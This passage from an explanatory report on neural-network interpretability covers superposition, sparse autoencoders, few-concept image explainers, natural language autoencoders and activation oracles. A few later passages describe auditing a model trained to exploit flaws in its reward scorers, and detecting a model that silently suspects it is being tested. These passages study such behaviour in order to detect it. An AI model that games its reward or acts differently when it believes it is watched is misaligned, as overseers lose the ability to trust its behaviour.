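# Can a Few Extracted Concepts Capture the Real Features of a Neural Network Layer?

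## What a layer contains, and three meanings of "faithful"

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and sends the new list to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an activation vector. In the simplest case, each number in the list belongs to one neuron, so a layer with d neurons produces d numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space. In large networks, d is in the thousands.

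The numbers have no labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, compares them to activity in a human brain, since both are rich in information and hard to decode. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have therefore developed methods that replace the list with something people can understand. Some reduce a layer to a handful of quantities from which the network's output can still be reconstructed. Others rewrite the list as many thousands of quantities, with only a few active at a time. The results often look meaningful, but that doesn't establish whether the network itself uses those quantities or whether they are one convenient summary among many.

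### Neurons, concepts and features

A layer would be easy to interpret if each neuron responded to only one thing, such as dog snouts or the colour red. Some neurons do behave this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of curve detectors in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, but notes that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are usually called polysemantic.

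Part of the explanation is that mixing can lower the loss. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict the right word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for both A and B.

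This report distinguishes between "concept" and "feature", which the literature uses interchangeably. A concept is a quantity that an explanation method extracts from an activation vector and presents to people as meaningful. A feature is a quantity that the network itself represents and uses. A concept may be a feature, a blend of several features, or something that merely correlates with a feature.

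Researchers have struggled to define "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered "any function of the input" too broad, since it would include "cat plus car", and "any property people can understand" too narrow, since a network that predicts protein structure may rely on chemistry that nobody yet understands. They leaned towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron", but conceded that this is slightly circular. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call features interpretable properties and formally define them as directions in activation space, which assumes without proof that features are interpretable and that they are directions. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that many researchers now call what an extraction method returns a "latent", because "feature" has several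 meanings. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the most demanding definition, requiring that a feature's activation both predict the presence of something and make a causal difference to the related behaviour.

### Directions and superposition

If single neurons are the wrong unit, combinations of neurons may be the right one. A direction is a fixed vector in activation space that gives each neuron a weight, such as "much of neuron 3, a little of neuron 17, minus some of neuron 40". An activation vector's score along a direction is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness. A network may come to represent furriness with one direction, and an input's score along that direction then represents how furry it is.

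The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. It holds that networks encode features as directions and that an activation vector x is their sum, each direction a multiplied by the strength z of its feature:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

Only the step from features to activation vector has to be this simple, though the features themselves may be very complicated functions of the input. Elhage and colleagues argue that we should expect this simplicity because a neuron in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out in a single step a feature that lies along a direction.

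Authors differ on whether the linear representation hypothesis claims that all features are directions (the strong version) or that some are (the weak version). Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite several published counterexamples to the strong version and object that the weak one is nearly impossible to refute, since any feature that doesn't fit can be excluded from the "some". "Linear" also has two meanings. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) separates the claim that each feature occupies a one-dimensional direction from the claim that features add and scale as vectors do. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, which seems fair given the mixed evidence.

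In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks, including one trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. With 80% sparsity (each feature absent from four inputs in five), it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. With 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

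This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, a reading of its neighbour gives 0.31 instead of 0, and a reading of either feature on the far side gives −0.81. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the −0.81, and a small threshold removes the 0.31. This works when few features are active together, but when many are, the small errors add up and the filter can no longer separate them from a real signal.

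Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many neurons a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active on any input. If a plain weighted sum has to read each feature to within a small error, on the order of k² log m neurons are enough, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the size of the layer. More elaborate decoding needs only about k log(m/k) neurons. They also show that the direction along which a layer *writes* a feature need not be the direction that best *reads* it. For example, the directions that write "cat" and "happy" can overlap, and a reader can still recover both features perfectly, provided the direction that reads "cat" is perpendicular to the one that writes "happy". "The direction of a feature" is therefore ambiguous even if the linear hypothesis is true.

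None of this proves that large networks store their features this way. The pentagon comes from a toy network. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, as in the one-neuron example above. They also point out that methods for finding superposed features can return interpretable results even when there is no superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

The most widely used of those methods is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of another network, which they leave unchanged. An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for every entry in a learned dictionary, setting negative results to zero:

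f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

Here Wₑ is a table of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in f(x) is the strength of one concept. The decoder multiplies each strength by the direction d that belongs to that concept and adds everything up, giving a reconstruction x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … . Training adjusts both parts so as to minimise, on average over a large collection of activation vectors,

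‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the number λ controls the trade-off between lower error and fewer, weaker concepts. The penalty uses the sum of the concepts' strengths because a count of active concepts, though more direct, changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training. However, an SAE could lower this sum without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Designers prevent this by holding each direction to length 1.

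The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Older techniques such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, cannot return more directions than the layer has dimensions, so they cannot undo superposition. Researchers add the sparsity penalty because the features they hope to find are sparse. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They treat a concept as normally inactive and its activation as the event to explain.

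A low loss does not show that the dictionary is right. Sharkey and colleagues point out that an SAE with a large enough dictionary can assign a separate entry to every activation vector it has seen. Such a dictionary would be very sparse and accurate, but it would explain nothing. Real SAEs are far from that limit, and they still lose information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million entries into OpenAI's GPT-4, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

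### Why "feature basis" is a loose phrase

People often call such a dictionary a feature basis, and Bricken and colleagues use the phrase "overcomplete linear basis". Strictly, a basis of a d-dimensional space has exactly d independent members, which give every point one set of coordinates. An overcomplete dictionary has more than d members, so a point's coordinates are not unique.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Take three directions of length 1: east (1, 0), north (0, 1) and a slanted one, (0.6, 0.8). The point (3, 4) is 3 steps east plus 4 steps north, or 5 steps along the slanted direction, or a mixture such as 2.5 slanted, 1.5 east and 2 north. Now suppose the point is an activation vector, and east stands for "feathers", north for "beak" and the slanted direction for "goldfinch". We can describe the vector as feathers and a beak or as just a goldfinch, and both descriptions rebuild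 it exactly.

Sparsity breaks the tie here, because the goldfinch description uses one concept instead of two, with a total strength of 5 instead of 7. The choice is less clear at the point (1, 3), where each description uses two concepts. The point is 1 east plus 3 north, or about 1.67 slanted plus 1.67 north. The SAE penalty is still lower for the slanted version, but only because its strengths have a smaller total, 3.33 against 4. The penalty doesn't take into account how the network uses the vector. More generally, Elhage and colleagues note that when features are less sparse than superposition requires, one activation vector has several possible reconstructions. Sparsity can make the description unique, but only under further conditions on the dictionary and on how many entries are active at once.

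### Three senses of faithfulness

Authors of explanation methods like to call their results faithful, and the word covers at least three different achievements.

Output agreement means that one can rebuild the network's output from the concepts. *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017) uses this sense. It compresses a layer of an image classifier into a few concepts and fits a weighted sum of them that mimics the classifier's score, bypassing the rest of the network. SAE researchers usually run a stricter test, in which they put the reconstructed vector back into the layer and let the network's later layers compute the output. Barez and colleagues describe the standard score for this test, loss recovery. If the loss is 3.0 for the intact network, 8.0 with the layer knocked out, and 3.5 with the reconstruction, the reconstruction has recovered 90% of the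 gap. Knocking out a layer often raises the loss so much that a high percentage can hide a real decline in performance.

Reconstruction means rebuilding the activation vector itself from the concepts. The usual measure is the share of the vector's variance that the concepts leave unexplained.

Causal use means that changing a concept inside the network changes the network's behaviour as the explanation predicts. Lee and colleagues insist that finding information in a layer does not show that later layers use it. Showing that they do requires an intervention. Barez and colleagues list three things to check: whether removing the component breaks the behaviour, whether keeping only that component preserves it, and whether other behaviours stay the same.

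An explanation can match a network's output without being faithful in the other senses. Suppose a layer has three neurons, which measure beaks, feathers and the brightness of the sky. The network's "bird" score is twice the beak number, and the beak and feather numbers happen to be equal in every available photograph. An explanation method extracts a single concept, feathers, and predicts that the score is twice the feather number.

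Output agreement is perfect on these photographs. Reconstruction fails because the activation vectors (3, 3, 0) and (3, 3, 8) give the same concept value, so the sky number can't be recovered from it. Causal use also fails. If the feather number is changed from 3 to 0, the explanation predicts that the score will drop from 6 to 0, but the score stays at 6. Testing more photographs of the same sort would not expose the mistake.

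Perfect reconstruction would guarantee output agreement, because the later layers would receive exactly the vector they normally receive. It would not guarantee causal use, because the goldfinch description and the feathers-and-beak description both rebuild the same point without error but differ in which concepts are available to change.

Qi and colleagues recognized the weakness of output agreement. The output is a single number, so that number could be the only "concept" and be perfectly faithful, yet useless as an explanation. They therefore also require the concepts to reconstruct part of the layer, but only part. A follow-up, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), explains that a complete reconstruction would include too much that is irrelevant to the output.

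Suppose five concepts rebuild an output almost perfectly, while other researchers say that the same layer holds thousands of features. These claims can both be true, because the five concepts account for one score, such as the score for one species of bird, and the layer serves every other output as well. It is still unclear what the five concepts are. They could be features that the network computes and later layers use, blends that no later layer separates, or stand-ins like the feathers above. The same uncertainty applies to the thousands. Bricken and colleagues asked whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They remained agnostic, though finding similar features in different networks inclined them towards thinking that features have some existence beyond any single model.

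## Compressing a layer into five concepts, or into a paragraph of text

Qi and colleagues wanted to explain image classifiers the way dictionaries usually explain things, through a few other concepts. For example, an animal is a bird because it has feathers, wings and a beak. Their 2017 method trains a small second network, the explainer, to compress one layer into about five concepts. The method is now mainly of historical interest, but its objective has a separate term for each property its designers wanted, so it is easy to tell which properties concern the network and which concern the reader.

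### The objective, term by term

The explainer has three parts. An encoder turns the activation vector into n concept values, E₁ to Eₙ. A linear readout multiplies each value by a learned weight v and adds up the results to estimate the classifier's score, y. A decoder tries to rebuild the activation vector from the concepts. The classifier's own weights stay fixed. Training minimises

mean (v₁E₁ + … + vₙEₙ − y)² + β · mean log(1 + qQₖ) + η · mean cos²(Eᵢ, Eⱼ)

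where β and η set how much the second and third terms count.

The first term rewards agreement with the classifier's output y, which is its raw score for one class. The score is taken before the classifier converts its scores into probabilities, so that the other classes don't affect it. Because the readout is a weighted sum, each concept adds a specific amount to the estimate. For one photograph of a European goldfinch, the first concept contributed 63.1 and the second 15.2. Qi and colleagues drew a heatmap for each concept, marking the pixels it depended on most. The first heatmap highlighted the golden feathers and the second the red forehead. People named the concepts by looking at the heatmaps, since the explainer had no labels for parts of birds.

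By itself, this term allows the empty explanation mentioned earlier, the degenerate solution in which the only concept is the score itself (E₁ = y and v₁ = 1). Partial versions occur in practice. When Qi and colleagues trained a three-concept explainer on the first term alone, two of its concepts were very similar and only one was positive.

The second term is meant to prevent this. Qₖ is the average squared error with which the decoder rebuilds neuron k. A single score contains too little information to rebuild thousands of neurons, so this term should push more information into the concepts. Because of the logarithm, training tends to rebuild some neurons well and others poorly. For example, if q is 1 and there are two neurons, errors of 1 and 1 give a penalty of ln 2 + ln 2, about 1.39, but errors of 0 and 2 give only ln 3, about 1.10. An ordinary sum of the errors would be 2 in both cases.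 The method is called a "sparse reconstruction autoencoder" because the decoder rebuilds only some of the neurons. In the sparse autoencoders described earlier, "sparse" means that few concepts are active at once.

The term raises the loss for the degenerate solution but still allows a similar one. An explainer could put the score in one concept, give the other four a readout weight of zero, and use those four to rebuild whichever neurons are easiest. That would satisfy the first term perfectly and the second fairly well. Something similar happened when Qi and colleagues allowed more than five concepts, and some contributed nothing to the estimate. They suggested that the classifier's decision about one bird may not depend on many high-level visual features. That may be right, but one would also expect some concepts to contribute nothing when there is only a single number to match.

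The third term, the pull-away term, keeps the concepts distinct. It treats each concept's values on all the training photographs as one vector and penalises the squared cosine of the angle between every pair of vectors. The penalty is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for proportional vectors. This helps the reader by avoiding duplicate explanations. It's less clear that it brings the concepts closer to the network's features, which may well be correlated. Beaks and feathers, for instance, appear together in most photographs of birds.

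### Different concepts, same output

Qi and colleagues tested the method on VGG19, an image classifier that they used to distinguish 200 bird species. Their encoder reduces the 4,096 neurons of the classifier's first fully connected layer to 800, then 100, then 5. They trained a separate explainer for each species, using 50 photographs of that species and 8,000 of others. They also trained explainers for ten kinds of room, using a related classifier, VGG16, and the Places collection of scene photographs.

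To measure output agreement, they replaced the classifier's score for a class with the explainer's estimate and counted how often the classifier's final answer stayed the same. They also measured how much the five heatmaps overlapped, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and five identical heatmaps would score about 2.8. They measured how widely each heatmap spread over the labelled parts of the bird as an entropy, so 1.97 corresponds to an even spread over about 7 of the 16 regions, and 2.44 to about 11. The table gives results for photographs not used to train the explainers, with overlap and spread for birds only.

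| What the encoder does | Same answer, birds | Heatmap overlap | Heatmap spread | Same answer, rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 99.99% | 0.66 | 1.97 | 94.79% |
| Matches the output only | 100% | 0.98 | 2.44 | 94.86% |
| Matches the output and rebuilds the whole layer | 99.98% | 0.88 | 2.20 | 93.29% |
| Rebuilds the layer only | 69.28% | 0.63 | 2.12 | 88.42% |
| Selects a few existing neurons (Lasso) | 71.53% | 1.21 | 2.11 | 88.55% |

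On birds, the first three encoders are within 0.02 percentage points of each other in output agreement, but their concepts differ. Heatmaps from the full objective cover about 7 regions each, while those from the plain encoder, which only matches the output, cover about 11. Output agreement therefore can't be used to decide which set is right. If anything, it favours the plain encoder, which is the most vulnerable to the degenerate solution. The argument for the full objective is that its heatmaps are tidier, which matters mainly to readers.

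The researchers acknowledge that the measure of spread also has limits. It makes sense only where localised parts decide the class, and six of the labelled parts are close together on the bird's head, so a slightly blurred heatmap there covers them all.

For rooms, the full method left 94.79% of answers unchanged, a gain of about six points over the 88.42% from an encoder with no term for matching the output. The bird results are much more impressive compared with a baseline. They also show that the score doesn't depend on just a few neurons. On a sample of 30 species, Lasso had an average error of 3.70 with about 8 neurons and 1.03 with 232, while five learned concepts had an error of 0.17 across all 200 species. But the target is one number per photograph, and a flexible encoder can compute that number from 4,096 inputs without finding the quantities the classifier uses.

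The result also depends on the chosen layer being close to the output. In a later journal version, which calls the method an explanation neural network (XNN), Qi and colleagues attached explainers to earlier, convolutional layers. The average error rose to 3.95 at the last of these layers and 10.88 at the first. They concluded that explaining the classifier faithfully from convolutional layers alone is difficult. So the bird experiments show that five numbers are enough for one score once most of the network's computation is complete, which is a much weaker result than finding five concepts that are used throughout the computation.

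### Masked images, surprising kitchens and a user study

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the heatmaps cover the parts of the image that matter. They blacked out every pixel whose response was below 5% of the heatmap's maximum, filled the gaps with an inpainting algorithm and gave the result to the classifier. On 30 species, accuracy was 0.880 on the original images, 0.843 on the images masked with the concepts' heatmaps and 0.674 on those masked with a single ordinary heatmap for the bird's score. Some of the concepts' advantage may come from keeping more of the picture, since five heatmaps with a 5% cut-off can keep more than one. The concepts divide up the important regions, but when the journal version repeats the test with equal numbers of pixels, they are hardly better than the single heatmap at finding those regions. With 1,000 pixels kept, accuracy was 0.830 for the concepts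 and 0.826 for the single heatmap.

Some of the concepts surprised the researchers. One kitchen concept consistently highlighted lamps, and one bedroom concept highlighted rectangular shapes such as picture frames and windows. They took this as a sign that the method can reveal things about a network that a fixed vocabulary of human concepts would miss. That may be true, but a heatmap on a lamp doesn't establish that the classifier would be less confident about a kitchen without a lamp.

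Other concepts blended several features, so a concept can evidently be as polysemantic as the neurons it was supposed to replace. One concept picked out the red spot on the head in male downy woodpeckers, but stripes on the head and body in females, which have no red spot. Qi and colleagues suggest that the algorithm packed extra features into this concept because its main feature was missing in half the birds.

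The journal version adds a user study. Thirty people sorted unlabelled images into groups, ten images at a time. Some images were of four similar gull species and others were of four types of breast cancer cell. Participants worked without heatmaps, with one heatmap per image, and with seven, one for each concept of a multi-class explainer. The researchers measured how well the groups matched the classifier's predictions. For gulls, the match was 56% without heatmaps, 62% with one and 72% with seven. For cells, it was 75%, 69.6% and 79%, and the improvement from no heatmaps to seven was not statistically significant. Another 14 people saw single heatmaps made by a different technique. Compared with people who saw the original single heatmaps, they did about as well on cells and slightly worse on gulls.

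The concepts clearly helped people sort gulls as the classifier does. But a concept that only correlates with what the classifier uses, such as feathers in place of beaks in the earlier example, would help in the same way. The next section covers larger tests of this kind on later concept methods for image classifiers.

### From five numbers to a few paragraphs

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method that compresses an activation vector from a layer into English. The method uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt asking for a description of the vector, with the vector itself inserted in place of a word, and produces four or five short snippets of text. The second, the activation reconstructor,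 ends at the layer the vector came from and has to reproduce the vector from the text alone.

The loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation vector and ĥ is its reconstruction. The researchers first scale every vector to length 1, so the text doesn't have to convey the vector's length. They train the reconstructor by ordinary regression. They train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, because its words are sampled and don't change smoothly with its weights. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer produces several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

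The usual score is the fraction of variance explained. A reconstructor that always returns the average vector scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If returning the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Training from scratch was unstable, so both copies are first trained on guesses from another language model, Claude Opus 4.5. It reads passages of text and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from activation vectors, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This step alone explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises that to between 0.6 and 0.8. Roughly half of the final score therefore comes from imitating one model's guesses about another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the prompt for the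 guesses "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

They also acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to what the activation vector contains. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from it keep the text in ordinary English. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became gibberish while the variance explained went up.

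In the bird explainer's degenerate solution, a concept could be a copy of the output. Similarly, the text here could be a private code between the two copies of the model, or it could repeat the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

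Copying is harder to dismiss. The verbalizer sometimes quotes its input verbatim, although the inputs in training were too long for it to quote in full. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, retrained the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and measured how much variance the input text alone could explain. A reconstructor that was given the last 12 tokens of the input (a token is a word or part of a word), with no description, explained 0.64 of the variance. A natural language autoencoder that read the activation vectors at 12 consecutive positions explained about 0.8. A text can therefore score 0.64 without describing anything the model is doing with its input. The figures for Claude models come from different networks, so we can't subtract this baseline from them, but it makes a variance explained of 0.7 seem much less impressive.

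### How much of the text is true

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders often contain false statements, which researchers call confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and that claims that recurred at several positions in the text were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

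They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the damage to the reconstruction. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, though the trend was noisy. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting a false claim on an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this ordering would also appear if the score measured how close a claim is to the subject. If the score measured truth, deleting any false claim would do the same damage.

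Their main objection is that a description could score well without correctly saying what a state does. They imagine a description that says a state becomes active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state, and the second says what it does. If the first is enough to locate the vector, the reconstruction will be just as good when the second is missing or false. The deletion experiment doesn't answer this objection, because it covered only claims about the input text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves say that its results don't extend to claims about the model's thinking.

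The objection seems right as a criticism of the score, but there is good evidence that the descriptions aren't empty. Bazzani and Mossing tested Qwen3-8B on guessing the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essayist. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the questions, the model did better with descriptions of its own activation vectors than with the original text. The vectors apparently contained information that the model couldn't output when prompted directly. However, the verbalizer is itself a capable language model and may make inferences that the original model never made.

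In another test, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data behind this motive succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when they used natural language autoencoders, and less than 3% of the time when they used other tools.

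Better reconstruction doesn't reliably make the text more useful, however. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several tests over 500 steps of training, and all improved in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about the period of a book and about the technique the model might have used to solve a mathematics problem. This is probably because the text has limited room, so details that help rebuild the vector displace details an investigator would want.

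They also tried rewarding true claims directly. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vaguer and more hedged. A short phase of it at the end made the checkable claims more accurate with little other loss. But the judge could check claims only against the input and its likely continuations, so the reward doesn't make claims about the model's inner workings more accurate.

### Steering with an edited description

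Because the reconstructor turns text into a vector, researchers can edit a description and test whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, also changed related words such as "carrot" and "habit", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation vector. When they scaled the difference up enough, the rabbit disappeared and the second line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". By their own estimate, the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

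A vector made from the word "mouse" may simply make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, then steered the model with the difference between the edited and original versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, although the edit hadn't mentioned odd numbers. The researchers conclude that the description captures a belief the model has about its situation.

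Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but doubt that the experiment shows it is a belief. The added vector might work like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised, or like a tendency towards a certain output. A comparison with random vectors can't distinguish between these possibilities. Small changes to the prompt also altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through the model's public interface. The rabbit experiment is better evidence, but only for the modest claim that something in the vector that the text identifies influences the rhyme.

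The same problem affects a more practical use of the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use them to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions mention testing more often in actual tests than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers rewrite the test to look realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the model's internal state merely registered that a prompt looked artificial. They add that researchers are usually advised to treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means, but that this is hardest to do for hidden beliefs and deception, where the tool would be most valuable.

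### Activation oracles

A related method, the activation oracle, is a language model that receives activation vectors from another model together with a question, such as "What is the secret word?", and answers in plain language. It involves no reconstruction. Anthropic describes training oracles on questions about a model's instructions, on yes-or-no questions about a text and on predicting the words before or after the vector's position. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, including finding a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. They did so even though they were trained using only the original model, before it learned the secret.

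An oracle is scored on whether its answer is correct, which is an advantage over natural language autoencoders when the correct answer is known. But the score doesn't show where the answer came from. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion itself. An oracle could infer "Irish" from those clues, which would misdescribe what the model represents even though the user is Irish.

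*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* argues that many of the successes may come simply from the oracle recovering the words near the vector, which it practices in much of its training, and paraphrasing them. On three tasks where this couldn't help, oracles performed at or near chance. In one, they had to predict a model's answer to an arithmetic problem before the model gave it, and they produced the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a forum post on this work, reports that in another test the oracle scored 0.55 at predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

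Natural language autoencoders also have difficulty predicting behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools for reading activation vectors, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They suggest that activation vectors may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, even an accurate description of a single vector will not supply that information.

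### What a good score leaves unchecked

Qi and colleagues scored the bird explainer's concepts on how well they reproduce one output, so the concepts can omit nearly everything else in the layer. The natural language autoencoder is scored on variance explained, which covers the whole activation vector but ignores the output. Suppose a vector has two independent parts, one with a variance of 9 and the other with a variance of 1, and later layers use only the second. A description that conveys the first part perfectly and leaves out the second explains 90% of the variance but misses everything that affects the output. The autoencoder's variance explained of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves plenty of room for such omissions. Among the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, Opus 4.6 had the lowest variance explained, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of informativeness.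 They caution that differences between the models make this result hard to interpret, but it does not support using variance explained to measure how informative a description is.

The methods also differ in whether anyone can test if the network causally uses what they extract. The bird explainer runs alongside the classifier, so turning down its "red forehead" concept lowers the explainer's estimate, by simple arithmetic, but doesn't change the classifier's score. The decoder could in principle supply a vector to put back into the layer, but its training deliberately lets it get some of the neurons wrong. Edited text can be turned into a vector and put back into the network, and an edit of this kind changed the rabbit to a mouse.

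Even there, the result depended on how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened. When they replaced the activation vector in Opus 4.6 with the reconstruction from the edited text, instead of adding a difference to it, the rhyme didn't change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, but there they used the layer where earlier research had located the planning. They suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several positions, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. If either of the first two explanations is right, a plan can be readable from a layer that isn't where the model relies on it.

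Šekrst and Geld propose a routine check that would at least separate tested claims from untested ones. An investigator changes one clause about what a state does and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the vector stays the same, the score never supported that clause, and the investigator should mark it as unverified. If the vector changes, the investigator can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts.

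## Benchmarks and user studies of few-concept explanations

The bird explainer learned its concepts partly by reproducing a class score. Most later methods for image classifiers extract concepts from a layer without using the network's output, then estimate how much each concept matters to a class. Their designers usually report high faithfulness, but it is much lower under stricter scoring.

### Factorising a layer

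A common technique is non-negative matrix factorisation, which Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, used in a method called ICE. The last convolutional layer of the classifier ResNet-50 divides a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid and produces an activation vector for each of the 49 positions. ICE stacks these vectors, from many photographs of one class, as the rows of a table A. The table has no negative entries because the layer ends with a ReLU. ICE then searches for two much smaller tables, also without negative entries, whose product is as close as possible to A:

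A ≈ SP

Each row of P is a direction that represents a concept. Each row of S gives the strengths of the concepts at one position. For example, if the concepts are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), strengths of 2 and 1 give the activation vector (4, 3, 3). Concepts can only add to each other, never cancel, so they tend to correspond to parts, such as a dog's eye or ear.

Zhang and colleagues compared matrix factorisation with principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering, using 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA reproduced the classifier's predictions best, with matrix factorisation close behind and clustering last. They also asked people to match a highlighted region to one of five candidate concepts and to name each candidate in a word or two, and concluded that the concepts from matrix factorisation were the easiest to interpret. The field has largely chosen this interpretability over PCA's greater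 accuracy. CRAFT, a later method, also uses matrix factorisation, and repeats it to split concepts into smaller ones.

Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *TraNCE* that adding up fixed directions is too simple for classes that differ only subtly. They replace the factorisation with a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a mean and a variance for each concept instead of a single value. During training, the autoencoder samples a value for each concept from its distribution, and a nonlinear decoder rebuilds the activation vector from these values. A penalty keeps the distributions close to a standard bell curve, so that similar vectors get similar concept values.

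TraNCE's measured gain over CRAFT is tiny. In eight comparisons (four kinds of animal, two classifiers), it matched the classifier's predictions better five times and worse three times, never by more than half a percentage point. For eagles on ResNet-50, it was also half a point behind PCA, which is linear. Akpudo and colleagues claim to prove that a valid decomposition should be nonlinear, but these results don't show that. Nonlinearity didn't get rid of duplicates either, since only 15 to 21 of the 32 concepts per class on ResNet-50 were clearly distinct.

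### Why the usual scores mislead

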